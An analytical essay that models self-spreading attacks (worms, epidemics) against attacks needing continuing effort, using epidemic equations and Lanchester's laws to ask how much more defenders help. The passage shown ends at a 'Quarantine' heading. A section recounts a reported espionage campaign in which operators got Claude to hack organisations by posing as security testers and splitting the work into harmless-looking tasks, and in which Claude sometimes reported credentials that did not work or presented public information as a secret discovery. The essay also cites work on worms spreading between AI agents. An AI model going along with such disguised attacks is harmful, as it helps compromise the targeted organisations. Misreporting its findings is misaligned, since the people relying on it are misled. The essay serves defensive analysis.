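# Attacks that spread by themselves and attacks that defenders can outnumber after launch

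## Two kinds of attack and the question of defender numbers

An infectious disease or a computer worm keeps spreading after its release without further work by the attacker. Most other attacks stop when the attacker stops working on them. The difference matters in public health, computer security and, more recently, debates about artificial intelligence, because it affects how well a large number of defenders can make up for a late start.

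In the spring of 2025, hackers broke into the computer network of Co-op, a British retailer, and went unnoticed for some time. They copied customer data and planned to install ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's systems so that the attackers can demand payment to restore them. Co-op's staff then spotted them and stopped the attack by taking the company's systems offline. This is the hackers' account, reported in the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*; Co-op declined to comment. ThaiCERT's *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses* (2025) instead credits Co-op's division of its network into segments. In both accounts, the attack depended on people carrying it out by hand and ended when they lost access. Marks & Spencer, which the same hackers say they attacked at Easter, lost control of more of its systems and still could not take online orders nearly three weeks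 later.

The other case began on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that broke into computers on the early internet, copied itself onto them and used each one to break into more. Within 24 hours it had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then online, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024). Morris could not direct the worm or stop it after its release. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), it contained code for reporting to a machine at Berkeley about once in every fifteen infections, but the code was faulty and never sent a report. Morris telephoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 the next morning with three short instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the warning took well over 24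 hours to get through. The worm would have spread just the same if Morris had vanished at six o'clock on the evening of its release, about an hour after the first recorded run.

Disconnecting from the network, which seems to have saved Co-op, had mixed results in 1988. Sites that quarantined themselves this way also slowed the spread of the repair instructions, which travelled over the same network as the worm.

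### Three kinds of attack

Attackers prepare an attack before launching it, for example by writing a worm, scouting a network or growing a pathogen, and many defences work only during this preparation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports legally requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Such screening does nothing against a pathogen that has already been released. How much a larger number of defenders can help after launch depends first of all on the kind of attack.

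A *self-propagating attack* makes copies of itself, so it grows after release without further effort by the attacker. The Morris worm and measles are both examples. Spafford defines a worm as a program that can run independently and send a fully working version of itself to other machines. In *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens*, Li and Knickerbocker compared worms with six common fatal diseases, including measles and malaria, and found that the two share many tactics for infecting and spreading.

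A *continuing-effort attack* stops when defenders remove its operators, supplies or control servers. The Co-op intrusion and a siege are both examples.

A *single-use attack*, such as a bomb, does its harm at once and neither spreads nor needs further effort. Defenders cannot outnumber this kind of attack after launch, even though it does not spread. More rescuers save more lives after an explosion, but the attack is already over. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The governments in his story act almost entirely before a bomb is used. They ban nuclear physics, confiscate glass and batteries, and put whole communities under surveillance.

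### Mixed cases and a test

These are the ends of a scale, and a good many real attacks fall somewhere between them.

A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices that act on an operator's commands. The code that recruits the devices may spread by itself, but the attacks they then carry out depend on those commands. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) describe a similar hybrid, a worm that passes from machine to machine but gets its updates from a central site. They point out that when every copy can pass on the whole program, removing the original source from the internet no longer blocks the spread. Defenders can still stop the attacks by cutting off the commands. In March 2026 US authorities moved against four botnets that, according to the US Justice Department, had hijacked more than three million devices. The operators of one of them, Aisuru, had allegedly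 issued over 200,000 attack commands. Cleaning that many routers and web cameras one by one would have been an enormous job. The authorities instead seized domains and virtual servers (Krebs on Security, 2026), aiming, according to CyberInsider, to cut communication between the controllers and the devices. The devices remain infected, though, and a new operator who finds a way to reach them can use them again.

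CyberDefenders' *Computer Worm* gives WannaCry as an example of ransomware that travels as a worm. Such ransomware spreads and encrypts files without human help, but people have to collect the payments and hand back the keys. Arresting those people would end the income but not the spread, and it might make things worse for victims who had been ready to pay.

*Clinical Overview of Anthrax*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes anthrax as not contagious and includes a bioterrorism attack among the ways of catching it. An archived US government page, *Anthrax*, describes person-to-person spread as rare rather than absent, and the spores as highly infective. The bacteria multiply inside each victim, but the number of victims depends on how many people the spores reach. A release therefore affects a population much as a bomb would, but with a delay that gives doctors some time to treat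 those who breathed in the spores.

Three questions are enough to place most attacks: does it copy itself, does it need its operator, and can the harm be undone?

| Attack | Copies itself? | Needs its operator? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-op intrusion | No | Yes | Systems yes, stolen data no |
| Morris worm | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Botnet | Often | Yes, for each attack | Mostly, once the traffic stops |
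| Worm carrying ransomware | Yes | Only to collect payment | With backups or keys |
| Anthrax release | Hardly ever between people | No | Partly, with early treatment |
| Bomb | No | No | No |

The answers in the last column do not follow from the other two. Defenders who win late cannot undo permanent harm that has already happened. Co-op shut its intruders out, but they had already taken the personal data of as many as 6.5 million members, and ThaiCERT puts the lost revenue at about £206 million. The Morris worm was beyond its author's control from the start, yet it probably did less permanent harm. Weaver and colleagues mention it among worms with no working payload, meaning code that does harm beyond the spreading itself, so the trouble came from network traffic and overloaded machines.

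### Growth and response

Whether defenders can catch up with a self-propagating attack depends on a few quantities that epidemiologists use all the time.

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected person or machine causes. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If each patient infects three others, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. If 100 patients infect only 50 people, and those 50 infect 25, the outbreak is dying out. In the basic model in Huang and Morris (2025, *Infectious Disease Modeling*), R at the start of an outbreak is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, divided by the rate of recovery. If an infected person infects someone every two days and recovers after six days, R is 3.

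That figure assumes that everyone is *susceptible*, which means that the attack can still infect them. If two-thirds of the population become immune, two of every three would-be infections fail, and an R of 3 falls to 1. For the same reason, an epidemic need not reach everybody. Huang and Morris show that in this model it ends with some people still susceptible, because the number of infectious people dwindles before everyone has been infected. The Morris worm's susceptible population was limited from the start to two families of computer, Sun 3 and VAX machines running versions of Berkeley Unix.

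R does not measure how fast an infection spreads. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) warns against reading R0, the starting value of R, as a rate over time, a measure of how severe a disease is, or a biological constant of the germ. Speed is measured by the *doubling time*, the time it takes for the number of infected people or machines to double. Two infections can each have an R of 2, but in one a patient infects the next two people after a week, and in the other after a day. Three weeks after a single first case, the slow infection produces eight new cases in its latest round, and the fast one produces about two million, if there are that many people left to infect.

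The matching quantity for defenders is *response capacity*, the number of cases or machines they can deal with per unit of time. According to *SAGE 8 minutes* (2020), the record of a meeting of the British government's scientific advisers, Public Health England could cope with five new COVID-19 cases a week on 18 February 2020, which meant isolating 800 contacts, or 160 per case. Modelling suggested that the agency might be able to handle 50 cases a week, though nobody had yet tested this with the staff who would do the work. If an outbreak doubles every week, a tenfold increase in capacity delays the point at which cases exceed it by a little over three weeks. Two days after the meeting, the advisers agreed that plans for discontinuing contact tracing were sensible, according to ITV News' *Widespread contact tracing of coronavirus patients was stopped* (2020).

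A defence like this one, whose response capacity stays the same while the attack grows, is a *fixed defence*. In a *growing defence*, capacity multiplies with use, as it would if each repaired machine passed the repair on. Weaver and colleagues describe one such program, CRClean, which its author never released. It was designed to wait on a machine until the Code Red II worm probed that machine, then break into the machine that sent the probe, remove the worm and install itself there.

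### What "more defenders" can mean

Talk of outnumbering an attack can refer to at least four things, and extra people do not help equally with each.

Defenders can watch for intrusions. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, investigated a break-in at another federal agency and found, among other failings, that nobody had continuously reviewed the alerts from its detection software. According to dates the security company Anvilogic quotes from CISA's account, the intruders got in on 11 July 2024, staff missed an alert on 15 July, and the intrusion went undetected for three weeks. One more person reviewing alerts might have caught it about two and a half weeks sooner, but a hundred more would probably have added little.

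Defenders can search for a weakness in the attack. Having more people can help a great deal here, because one person's discovery can serve everyone, but only if the others hear about it. Spafford's chronology of 3 November 1988 shows how slowly such discoveries can spread. One of the worm's ways in was a flaw in fingerd, a program that answered queries about a computer's users. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out how the worm exploited it by 8.07 in the morning, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. Mike Spitzer and Mike Rowan at Purdue discovered the same thing at six in the evening, but a mail error kept their explanation on campus. Bill Sommerfield at MIT worked it out an hour later and telephoned Berkeley. The worm hunters' mailing list did not receive a description until 7.37 that evening, when one came from Rochester. Purdue also found that simply creating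 a directory with a particular name in a particular place stopped the worm from infecting a machine at all.

More people can treat patients or repair machines, and this work grows with the damage. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 computers and found between a third and a half of them infected. Purdue's staff found that the worm had got back into machines they had already patched, because the patch closed only one of its routes. Doubling the number of people at most doubles how much of this work gets done in a day. This helps greatly if the attack stays the same size, but if it grows exponentially, the extra people delay the point at which cases exceed capacity by at most one doubling time.

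Finally, there can be more protected targets. Copies of the worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours and never got in, because none of the machines was susceptible. A company that keeps out a human intruder mainly protects itself, and the intruder may try another firm. An immune machine or person also protects others by never becoming a source of infection, which lowers R for everybody. In this sense, vaccinated people count as defenders even though they do no work.

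The question of defender numbers now comes up in connection with AI because some people expect many well-behaved systems to overwhelm a hostile one. Boaz Barak argues in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Others reply that one release of something that spreads could be enough to do the damage. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* contrasts a virus, which replicates itself, with vaccines, which take a lot of effort to make and distribute. Amodei has the same worry about biology but is more hopeful about cyberattacks.

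## Models of attacks that need continuing effort

Defenders can beat an attack that needs continuing effort by removing the people or machines that carry it out, and each one they remove makes the rest of the fight easier. The best-known mathematics of such a fight comes from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), in which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wanted to work out how much an army gains by concentrating its forces. Military modellers still use his equations to estimate losses.

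### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester began by contrasting swords with guns. When lines of men fight hand to hand, each man ordinarily faces one opponent, so a general who sends twice as many men to one part of the field gets hardly any more of them fighting at once. With rifles, many men can shoot at the same few enemies, so each man on the smaller side has more people firing at him than he can fire back at.

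Let A be the number of attackers and B the number of defenders. Let a be the number of defenders that one attacker puts out of action per hour, and b the number of attackers that one defender puts out of action per hour. With aimed fire, the two sides shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The attackers' losses depend on how many defenders are shooting and how well they shoot, and the reverse holds for the defenders' losses. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gets from here to the main result in two steps. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating then gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

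aA² − bB² = constant

Because this quantity cannot change sign, only one side can reach zero. The attackers win if aA² is larger than bB² at the start, and lose if it is smaller. A side's fighting strength is therefore its members' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, which is why Lanchester called this the N-square law.

Hand-to-hand fighting follows a linear law instead, because equal numbers are fighting on both sides at any moment. So does unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding, because a larger force in the wood also gives the shells more to hit. For unaimed fire the equations become

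dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

where a and b now also depend on the size of the area under fire. The constant quantity is aA − bB, so strength rises in step with numbers and no faster.

Suppose 100 attackers fight 300 equally effective defenders until one side is destroyed. The defenders win under both laws. Under the square law, the number of surviving defenders is the square root of 300² − 100², or about 283, so they lose only 17. Under the linear law, they lose 100. To fight to a draw, each attacker would have to be nine times as effective as a defender under the square law, but only three times as effective under the linear law.

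The advantage disappears if the larger side fights in separate groups. Lanchester's example is an army of 50,000 that meets one army of 40,000 and then another of 30,000. The squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest, so the sides are evenly matched. If the two smaller armies join first, their 70,000 men have almost twice the strength of the 50,000.

One of the two main assumptions here is that everyone can engage. MacKay examines a case in which a few very effective fighters face a huge crowd whose members cannot all fight at once, and finds that the linear law better describes at least the early part of the battle, even if everyone is aiming.

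The other assumption is that the fight lasts. Suppose each person in the example puts one enemy out of action every ten hours on average. The 300 defenders then need about three and a half hours to put all 100 attackers out of action. If the attackers need only the first 20 minutes to do their damage, 90 of them will still be active after that time, and doubling the defenders to 600 would only reduce that to 80. As an attack gets quicker, it becomes more like a single-use attack, and a numerical advantage has less time to take effect.

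### Tests on real battles

Lanchester knew that his equations left out morale, leadership and luck. He defended them by arguing that comparing armies by counting them is also mathematics, only cruder. The evidence that the square law describes real battles is weak.

The square law's best result comes from the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, cite a fit with an R² of 0.99, meaning that the law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. On the same battle, the linear law scored 0.90, and the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored 0.94. Because the three scores are so close, Iwo Jima is poor evidence for any one of the laws.

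Researchers later obtained day-by-day figures for two much larger battles, the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, found that the linear law fitted the Ardennes, but used only ten days of the fighting. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added the air sorties and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried all three laws on both battles. None fitted particularly well, and none consistently did better than the others. According to Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, the R² values in that study were around 0.3 for the Ardennes when tanks and guns were counted as well as soldiers, and around 0.1 for Kursk.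 The Dupuy Institute, whose databases include one on Kursk, says of the tests on these two battles that "they failed".

One study got much better results for Kursk, an R² of about 0.8, by splitting the battle into phases such as attack on prepared defences and withdrawal. But Pincombe and colleagues point out that using the average losses in each phase also gave 0.8. Knowing the kind of fighting helped a great deal, and Lanchester's equations added little.

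Pincombe and colleagues also found a likely reason for the failure. From the fourth to the fourteenth day of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition that German troops fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action. If more soldiers do not mean more shooting, the assumption that everyone engages is wrong. MacKay offers an explanation that is less damaging to the model. A battle with good daily records is probably a series of small engagements, because the continuous heavy fighting that the model describes would leave few people free to keep records.

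The square law fits air combat no better, although Lanchester expected it to apply there. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns in a 2014 article in the RAF's *Air Power Review* and found no square law in the fighting itself. They found that attack and defence follow different rules, which neither of Lanchester's laws allows for.

Numbers still matter, but views differ widely on how much. The views are easiest to compare by the power to which each raises the size of a force. M. Osipov, who published similar equations in Russia in 1915 and checked them against historical battles, proposed a power of 1.5 for large battles. An analysis by Hartley that MacKay cites covers a range of battles and implies a power of about 0.7. These rules give very different answers for the 100 attackers and 300 defenders.

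| Rule | Power of numbers | How much better each attacker must be to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 9 times |
| Osipov's rule for large battles | 1.5 | 5.2 times |
| Linear law | 1 | 3 times |
| Hartley's fit | 0.7 | 2.2 times |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | No better; numbers make no difference |

Anyone who argues that three defenders per attacker are plenty needs to say which row applies.

### Attempts against layers of defence

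Hackers rarely wear each other down the way armies do, because an attacker usually loses little when a break-in fails and can try again. So for computer attacks, it is often more useful to estimate the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for this. Suppose an organisation has n defences, such as a password system, a firewall and software that flags odd behaviour, and each fails against a given attempt with probability p. If the defences fail independently, one attempt passes all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

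L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each defence stops nine attempts in ten (p = 0.1) and the attackers try 1,000 times, three layers give them about a 63% chance of getting in. A fourth layer cuts that to about 10%, and a fifth to about 1%. To get back to 63% against four layers, the attackers would need 10,000 attempts, and each further layer would multiply that number by ten. Weak defences can also work if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time hold the chance of a breach by five attackers to one in a thousand.

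The formula's accuracy depends on the layers being independent. If the four layers share a flaw, perhaps because they rely on the same piece of software, and one attempt in 1,000 finds it and passes all four at once, the chance of a breach rises from 10% to about 67%. A fifth layer with the same flaw would lower it only to about 64%, so defenders who buy more of the same product gain far less than the formula predicts.

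Attackers also depend on their attempts being independent of one another. If 1,000 copies of a worm all try the same trick, a defence that stops the first copy will generally stop the rest. Lohn therefore describes current large automated attacks as mostly either succeeding everywhere on a given target or failing everywhere. He worries that AI agents could be inventive enough to make every attempt different.

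Attackers might also learn. If they remember how they got past each defence and the defenders do not notice, they can tackle the layers one at a time. With p = 0.1 and four layers, they then fail about 36 times on average before succeeding, whereas attackers who start afresh each time need about 10,000 attempts. Layers alone are a poor defence against attackers who learn, so defenders also need to detect attempts.

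This is one place where more defenders, or AI systems that read alerts, can help after an attack has begun. Lohn works through a case in which 100,000 separate attackers, who all learn, face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The defenders throw out any attacker they detect and repair what he broke. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 defences is still under 5%, and doubling the detection rate would reduce that chance to less than one in ten million. A repair made because of one attacker may also shut out others who had found the same weakness, a benefit that Lohn leaves out.

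Defences can be worth having even if all of them can eventually be beaten, as long as each delays the intruder enough for someone to notice. In Lohn's model, the chance of getting past n defences unnoticed is e raised to the power −λτn, where λ is the rate at which defenders detect an intruder and τ is the time each defence takes to beat. If AI made both sides twice as fast, λ would double and τ would halve, so a single attempt would be as likely to succeed as before. But attackers could make more attempts each month, so more attempts would succeed. Lohn finds that a few extra layers of defence can offset this. Compensating is harder when only attackers speed up.

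The calculation is limited because it covers only one organisation at a time and counts defences rather than defenders. Extra layers can also slow down the organisation's own staff, which is one reason not to keep adding them.

### More resources on both sides

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to the summary of their cybersecurity work in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

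When attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, the early improvement can favour attack and the later improvement defence. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, about nine are usable. The number rises to about 25 if each finds half, then falls to about nine at 90% and about one at 99%.

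Defenders are not guaranteed to reach the later stage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that companies must spend the money, and that attackers who invest will gain against defenders who do not, whatever the curve looks like. The pattern also does not hold for every kind of attack. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation among military technologies, with missiles likely to favour attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

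The idea that defenders benefit from outnumbering attackers also has a long history in computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one. One of the defensive arguments is that "there are more defenders than attackers". Nearly everyone with a computer has to defend it, while few people attack. When one defender discovers a new technique, others can quickly get the means to recognise it, often through automatic antivirus updates. Attackers who share their techniques on hacking forums risk teaching defenders too. The large number of customers for security products also funds better ones. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* adds that the world spends considerably more on cyber defence than on attack.

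But these defenders are scattered and guard different things. A bank's extra security staff don't help a hospital unless they share what they learn. In Lanchester's terms, they are a divided army. If the 300 defenders from the earlier example fought in ten groups of 30, and the 100 attackers met the groups one after another, the attackers would win under the square law, with about 32 of them left.

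A defender who finds more weaknesses than the attacker may still be vulnerable. Lohn imagines a defender who finds and fixes a million ways in, and an attacker who finds only a thousand. If the defender has missed even one of the thousand, the attacker can use it. The defender is much safer if the attacker finds only weaknesses that the defender has already found, but it is hard to know in advance which case applies.

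Defenders are also slower than their numbers suggest because, unlike attackers, they have to be careful to keep their systems working while they repair them. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors. Accidents like this give organisations good reason to test a repair before installing it.

Sharing information makes many separate defenders more like one large force. Golden Gate Institute gives the example of someone sending fraudulent emails. The more people he writes to in one organisation, the more likely it is that somebody reports him and the administrator blocks the rest. He can avoid this by spreading his emails over many organisations, but only if they do not tell each other about them. One expert the institute consulted described the same pattern with newly discovered flaws, where ransomware groups rush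 to use a cheap one and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

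Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got it to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by how useful it might be. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the final choice of what to take. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. A small team could therefore run many intrusions at once, and Lohn's formula is meant to model this growth in the attackers' numbers.

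The attack still needed its operators, partly because Claude made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords and other credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its findings.

More importantly, the attackers reached Claude through accounts that Anthropic could close. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Each ban reduced the attackers' capacity, however many tasks the account had been running. Anthropic needed the ability to recognise and close these accounts, rather than more agents than the attackers had, so this was not a Lanchester-style battle. A worm that ran its own AI model on hijacked computers would leave no such account to close.

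The bans may not have ended every intrusion. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed other teams lasting access to some victims' systems. Those teams could continue without Claude until each victim found them and removed them from its network.

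## Models of attacks that spread by themselves

A worm or a virus turns its victims into new attackers, so the attacking side grows faster the more victims it has. In Lanchester's combat models, by contrast, both sides can only shrink. Epidemiologists worked out equations for this kind of accelerating growth about a century ago, and computer scientists have applied them to malicious software since at least 1991.

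### How an infection grows

Take a network of N vulnerable machines. I of them have the worm and S are still susceptible, so S + I = N. Each infected machine tries targets at random, and would infect β machines an hour if every target were susceptible. Only a share S/N of them are, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N

At first S is almost equal to N, so the rate is close to βI. That is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β. Later, more and more attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth slows to nothing. Starting from I₀ infected machines, the exact solution is

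I(t) = I₀e^(βt) / [1 + (I₀/N)(e^(βt) − 1)]

On a graph this makes an S-shaped curve, with a start that looks harmless, a steep middle and a flat top.

Shakkottai and Srikant (2006), in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, use the curve to estimate how long defenders have to respond. Starting from one infected machine, a worm reaches half the population after about (ln N)/β hours. For a worm like Code Red, which broke out in July 2001, they assume N = 360,000 vulnerable machines and β = 1.8 infections an hour, which gives about seven hours. A population ten times as large would add only about 1.3 hours, because the time grows with the natural logarithm of N.

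The equation describes an average worm, but a real one may by chance spread faster. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, with a slightly faster pace of about three infections an hour. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. The results differed because a worm that finds its first few victims quickly stays ahead for the rest of the outbreak. Moore and colleagues therefore judged every defence by how it did in 95 runs out of 100 rather than by its average.

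### The share that must be immune

So far, an infected machine stays infected for good, but people usually recover. If R is the figure for a fully susceptible population and a share v becomes immune, each case causes only R(1 − v) new ones. This is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R

For an R of 3 this gives two-thirds, as in the earlier example. For more contagious infections, *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* gives 75% when R is 4, 80% when it is 5, 90% when it is 10 and 95% when it is 20. More people must be vaccinated if the vaccine protects only some of those who take it. If it protects 90% of them, 74% of people must take it when R is 3, and when R is 20 the threshold can't be reached even if everybody takes it.

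People who have recovered also count towards the threshold if recovery leaves them immune. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* explains that vaccination is attractive because it can bring R below 1 while people go on meeting each other as usual.

The formula concerns protected targets and has no term for the number of people treating the sick. Once enough targets are protected, an outbreak shrinks by itself, but it is difficult to protect that many before the S-curve turns steep.

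The same arithmetic applies to groups of AI agents that pass messages to each other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that trade on financial markets, assumes that a compromised agent reaches k others and takes over each with probability p, so R is k times p. Making agents ten times harder to fool therefore does not lower R if each message also reaches ten times as many of them. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of agents minus one, so R rises as the forum grows. R passes the threshold even for the most resistant model in the comparison once the forum has more than ten agents.

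*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a worm spreads when it can reinfect agents that operators have cleaned. It assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per round and that 40 to 84% of these contacts cause an infection, depending on the model, so each infected agent infects 2 to 4.2 others per round. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per round, about 95% of all agents stay infected even with the most resistant model. By the same formula, cleaning half of the infected agents per round would still leave 37% of all agents infected, and operators would have to clean more than two-thirds per round to end the outbreak.

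### What extra defenders gain

Suppose new cases start at c a day and double every T days, so that after t days there are c × 2^(t/T) of them a day. The defenders can deal with K cases a day and no more. Cases reach that limit when

t = T log₂(K/c)

If there are m times as many defenders, K becomes mK, and the attack reaches the limit T log₂ m later. Doubling the defenders therefore adds one doubling time, regardless of the initial number. The table shows the delay for three attacks: a disease that doubles every three days, a worm that spreads at the rate Shakkottai and Srikant assume for Code Red, and a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer did at first in 2003.

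| Defenders multiplied by | Doublings gained | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 23 minutes | Doubling every 8.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 days | 23 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 days | 77 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 100 | 6.6 | 20 days | 2.6 hours | 56 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 days | 3.8 hours | 85 seconds |

The usefulness of the delay depends on what people can do in that time. Twenty days is long enough to train staff or close schools, while people could hardly read an alert in 56 seconds.

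This derivation assumes that the defenders' work does not slow the growth. If it does, extra defenders can help much more than the table indicates. Models of both patching and contact tracing include such cases.

### Fixed servers and patches that machines pass on

Shakkottai and Srikant compare two ways of distributing a patch that removes the worm from an infected machine and closes the hole the worm exploits, so a patched machine can never catch the worm again. They measure time in units of 1/β, the average time an infected machine takes to infect another early in the outbreak. For Code Red this is 33 minutes.

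In their first system, P₀ servers each hand out γ patches per unit of time. Writing P for the number of patched machines, the equations are

dP/dt = γP₀

dI/dt = SI/N − γP₀I/(S + I)

The defence is fixed, with the number of patched machines rising at a constant rate. In the second equation, the first term is the worm's growth and the second is the share of patches that happen to go to infected machines.

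In the second system, every machine that has the patch offers it to others. P₀ is now only the number of machines that have it at the start, and γ is the speed of the patch divided by the speed of the worm:

dP/dt = γP(S + I)/N

dI/dt = SI/N − γPI/N

The patch now follows the same S-curve as the worm, which makes this a growing defence.

Shakkottai and Srikant checked the model for fixed servers against internet measurements of Code Red. They estimated that defenders had patched roughly 14,000 machines an hour, and the predicted curve matched the measured one fairly well until the worm stopped spreading and began attacking websites. Nobody had built the growing defence, so its results come only from simulation, starting with 25 infected machines and ten patched ones.

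| Defence | Peak number infected | Time of peak | Worm gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed servers, 14,000 patches an hour | about 230,000 | 7.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Machines pass on the patch as fast as the worm spreads | about 110,000 | 5.8 hours | 14 hours |
| Machines pass on the patch twice as fast | about 1,800 | 2.7 hours | 5.3 hours |

With fixed servers, about 200,000 machines have the worm after seven hours, even though each server works much faster than an infected machine. If there were 25 servers, each delivered around 300 patches in the time an infected machine took to infect one other. A growing defence with only a twofold speed advantage keeps the peak more than 100 times lower.

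The reason is in the formula for the peak. When γ is above 1 in the growing defence, the highest number of infected machines is approximately

γI₀N^(1/γ) / [P₀^(1/γ)(1 + γ)^(1 + 1/γ)]

The relative speed γ is in the exponent of N, so if the patch spreads twice as fast as the worm, the peak grows only with the square root of the population. The starting number P₀ has a much weaker effect. Starting with 100 patched machines instead of ten would cut the peak from 1,800 to about 580, but keeping ten and raising γ from 2 to 3 would cut it to about 390. If the patch is no faster than the worm, the worm still reaches a sizeable fraction of the network.

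*On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) found a similar dependence on speed in a system where alerted servers patch the machines around them. The number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate.

Slowing the worm therefore helps as much as speeding up the patch. One proposal was to limit how quickly any machine can open connections to machines it has not contacted before. According to Moore and colleagues, this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine did it, with little effect on ordinary traffic, but the worm would still grow exponentially. The limit mostly delays the worm if the defence is fixed, but if the defence grows, the limit could raise γ from 1 to 10, as long as it does not also slow the patch.

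Shakkottai and Srikant go too far when they call patching from a fixed number of servers "a futile activity". In their own solution, doubling the servers' output would cut the peak number of infected machines to about 80,000, and quadrupling it to 56,000 patches an hour would cut the peak to about 1,400. At the higher rate, the servers would patch all 360,000 machines in under six and a half hours, about as fast as the worm could infect them. These gains are much larger than one or two doubling times of the worm's growth, because patching this fast leaves the worm fewer machines to infect.

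But a fixed defence has to be very large to do this, and it would need roughly eight times the capacity for a network with ten times as many machines. The growing defence could still start from the same ten machines, and its peak would only about triple.

### Early warning

Someone has to notice the worm before any of this can begin. Shakkottai and Srikant also work out how many machines defenders must watch. The more machines defenders watch, the sooner a worm that picks targets at random will hit one of them. If defenders watch one machine in 13, they can expect the first hit when about 13 machines have the worm.

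In general, watching N/ln N machines is enough to detect the worm after about (ln ln N)/β. In the Code Red example, watching 28,000 of the 360,000 machines would give a warning after 1.4 hours. For a faster worm, with 85,000 targets and 1.5 infections a minute, watching 7,500 machines would give a warning after 1.6 minutes. If every address on the internet of the time were a possible target, defenders would have to watch more than 100 million of them. Shakkottai and Srikant conclude that nobody could do this without help from network operators or the machines' owners.

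In the Code Red example, watching a tenth as many machines delays the warning by only about 1.3 hours, in which the infection doubles a little over three times. The number of doubling times gained by adding watchers grows with the logarithm of how many there are, as it does for extra staff with a fixed capacity. A few well-placed watchers may be enough against a slow infection.

### Quarantine

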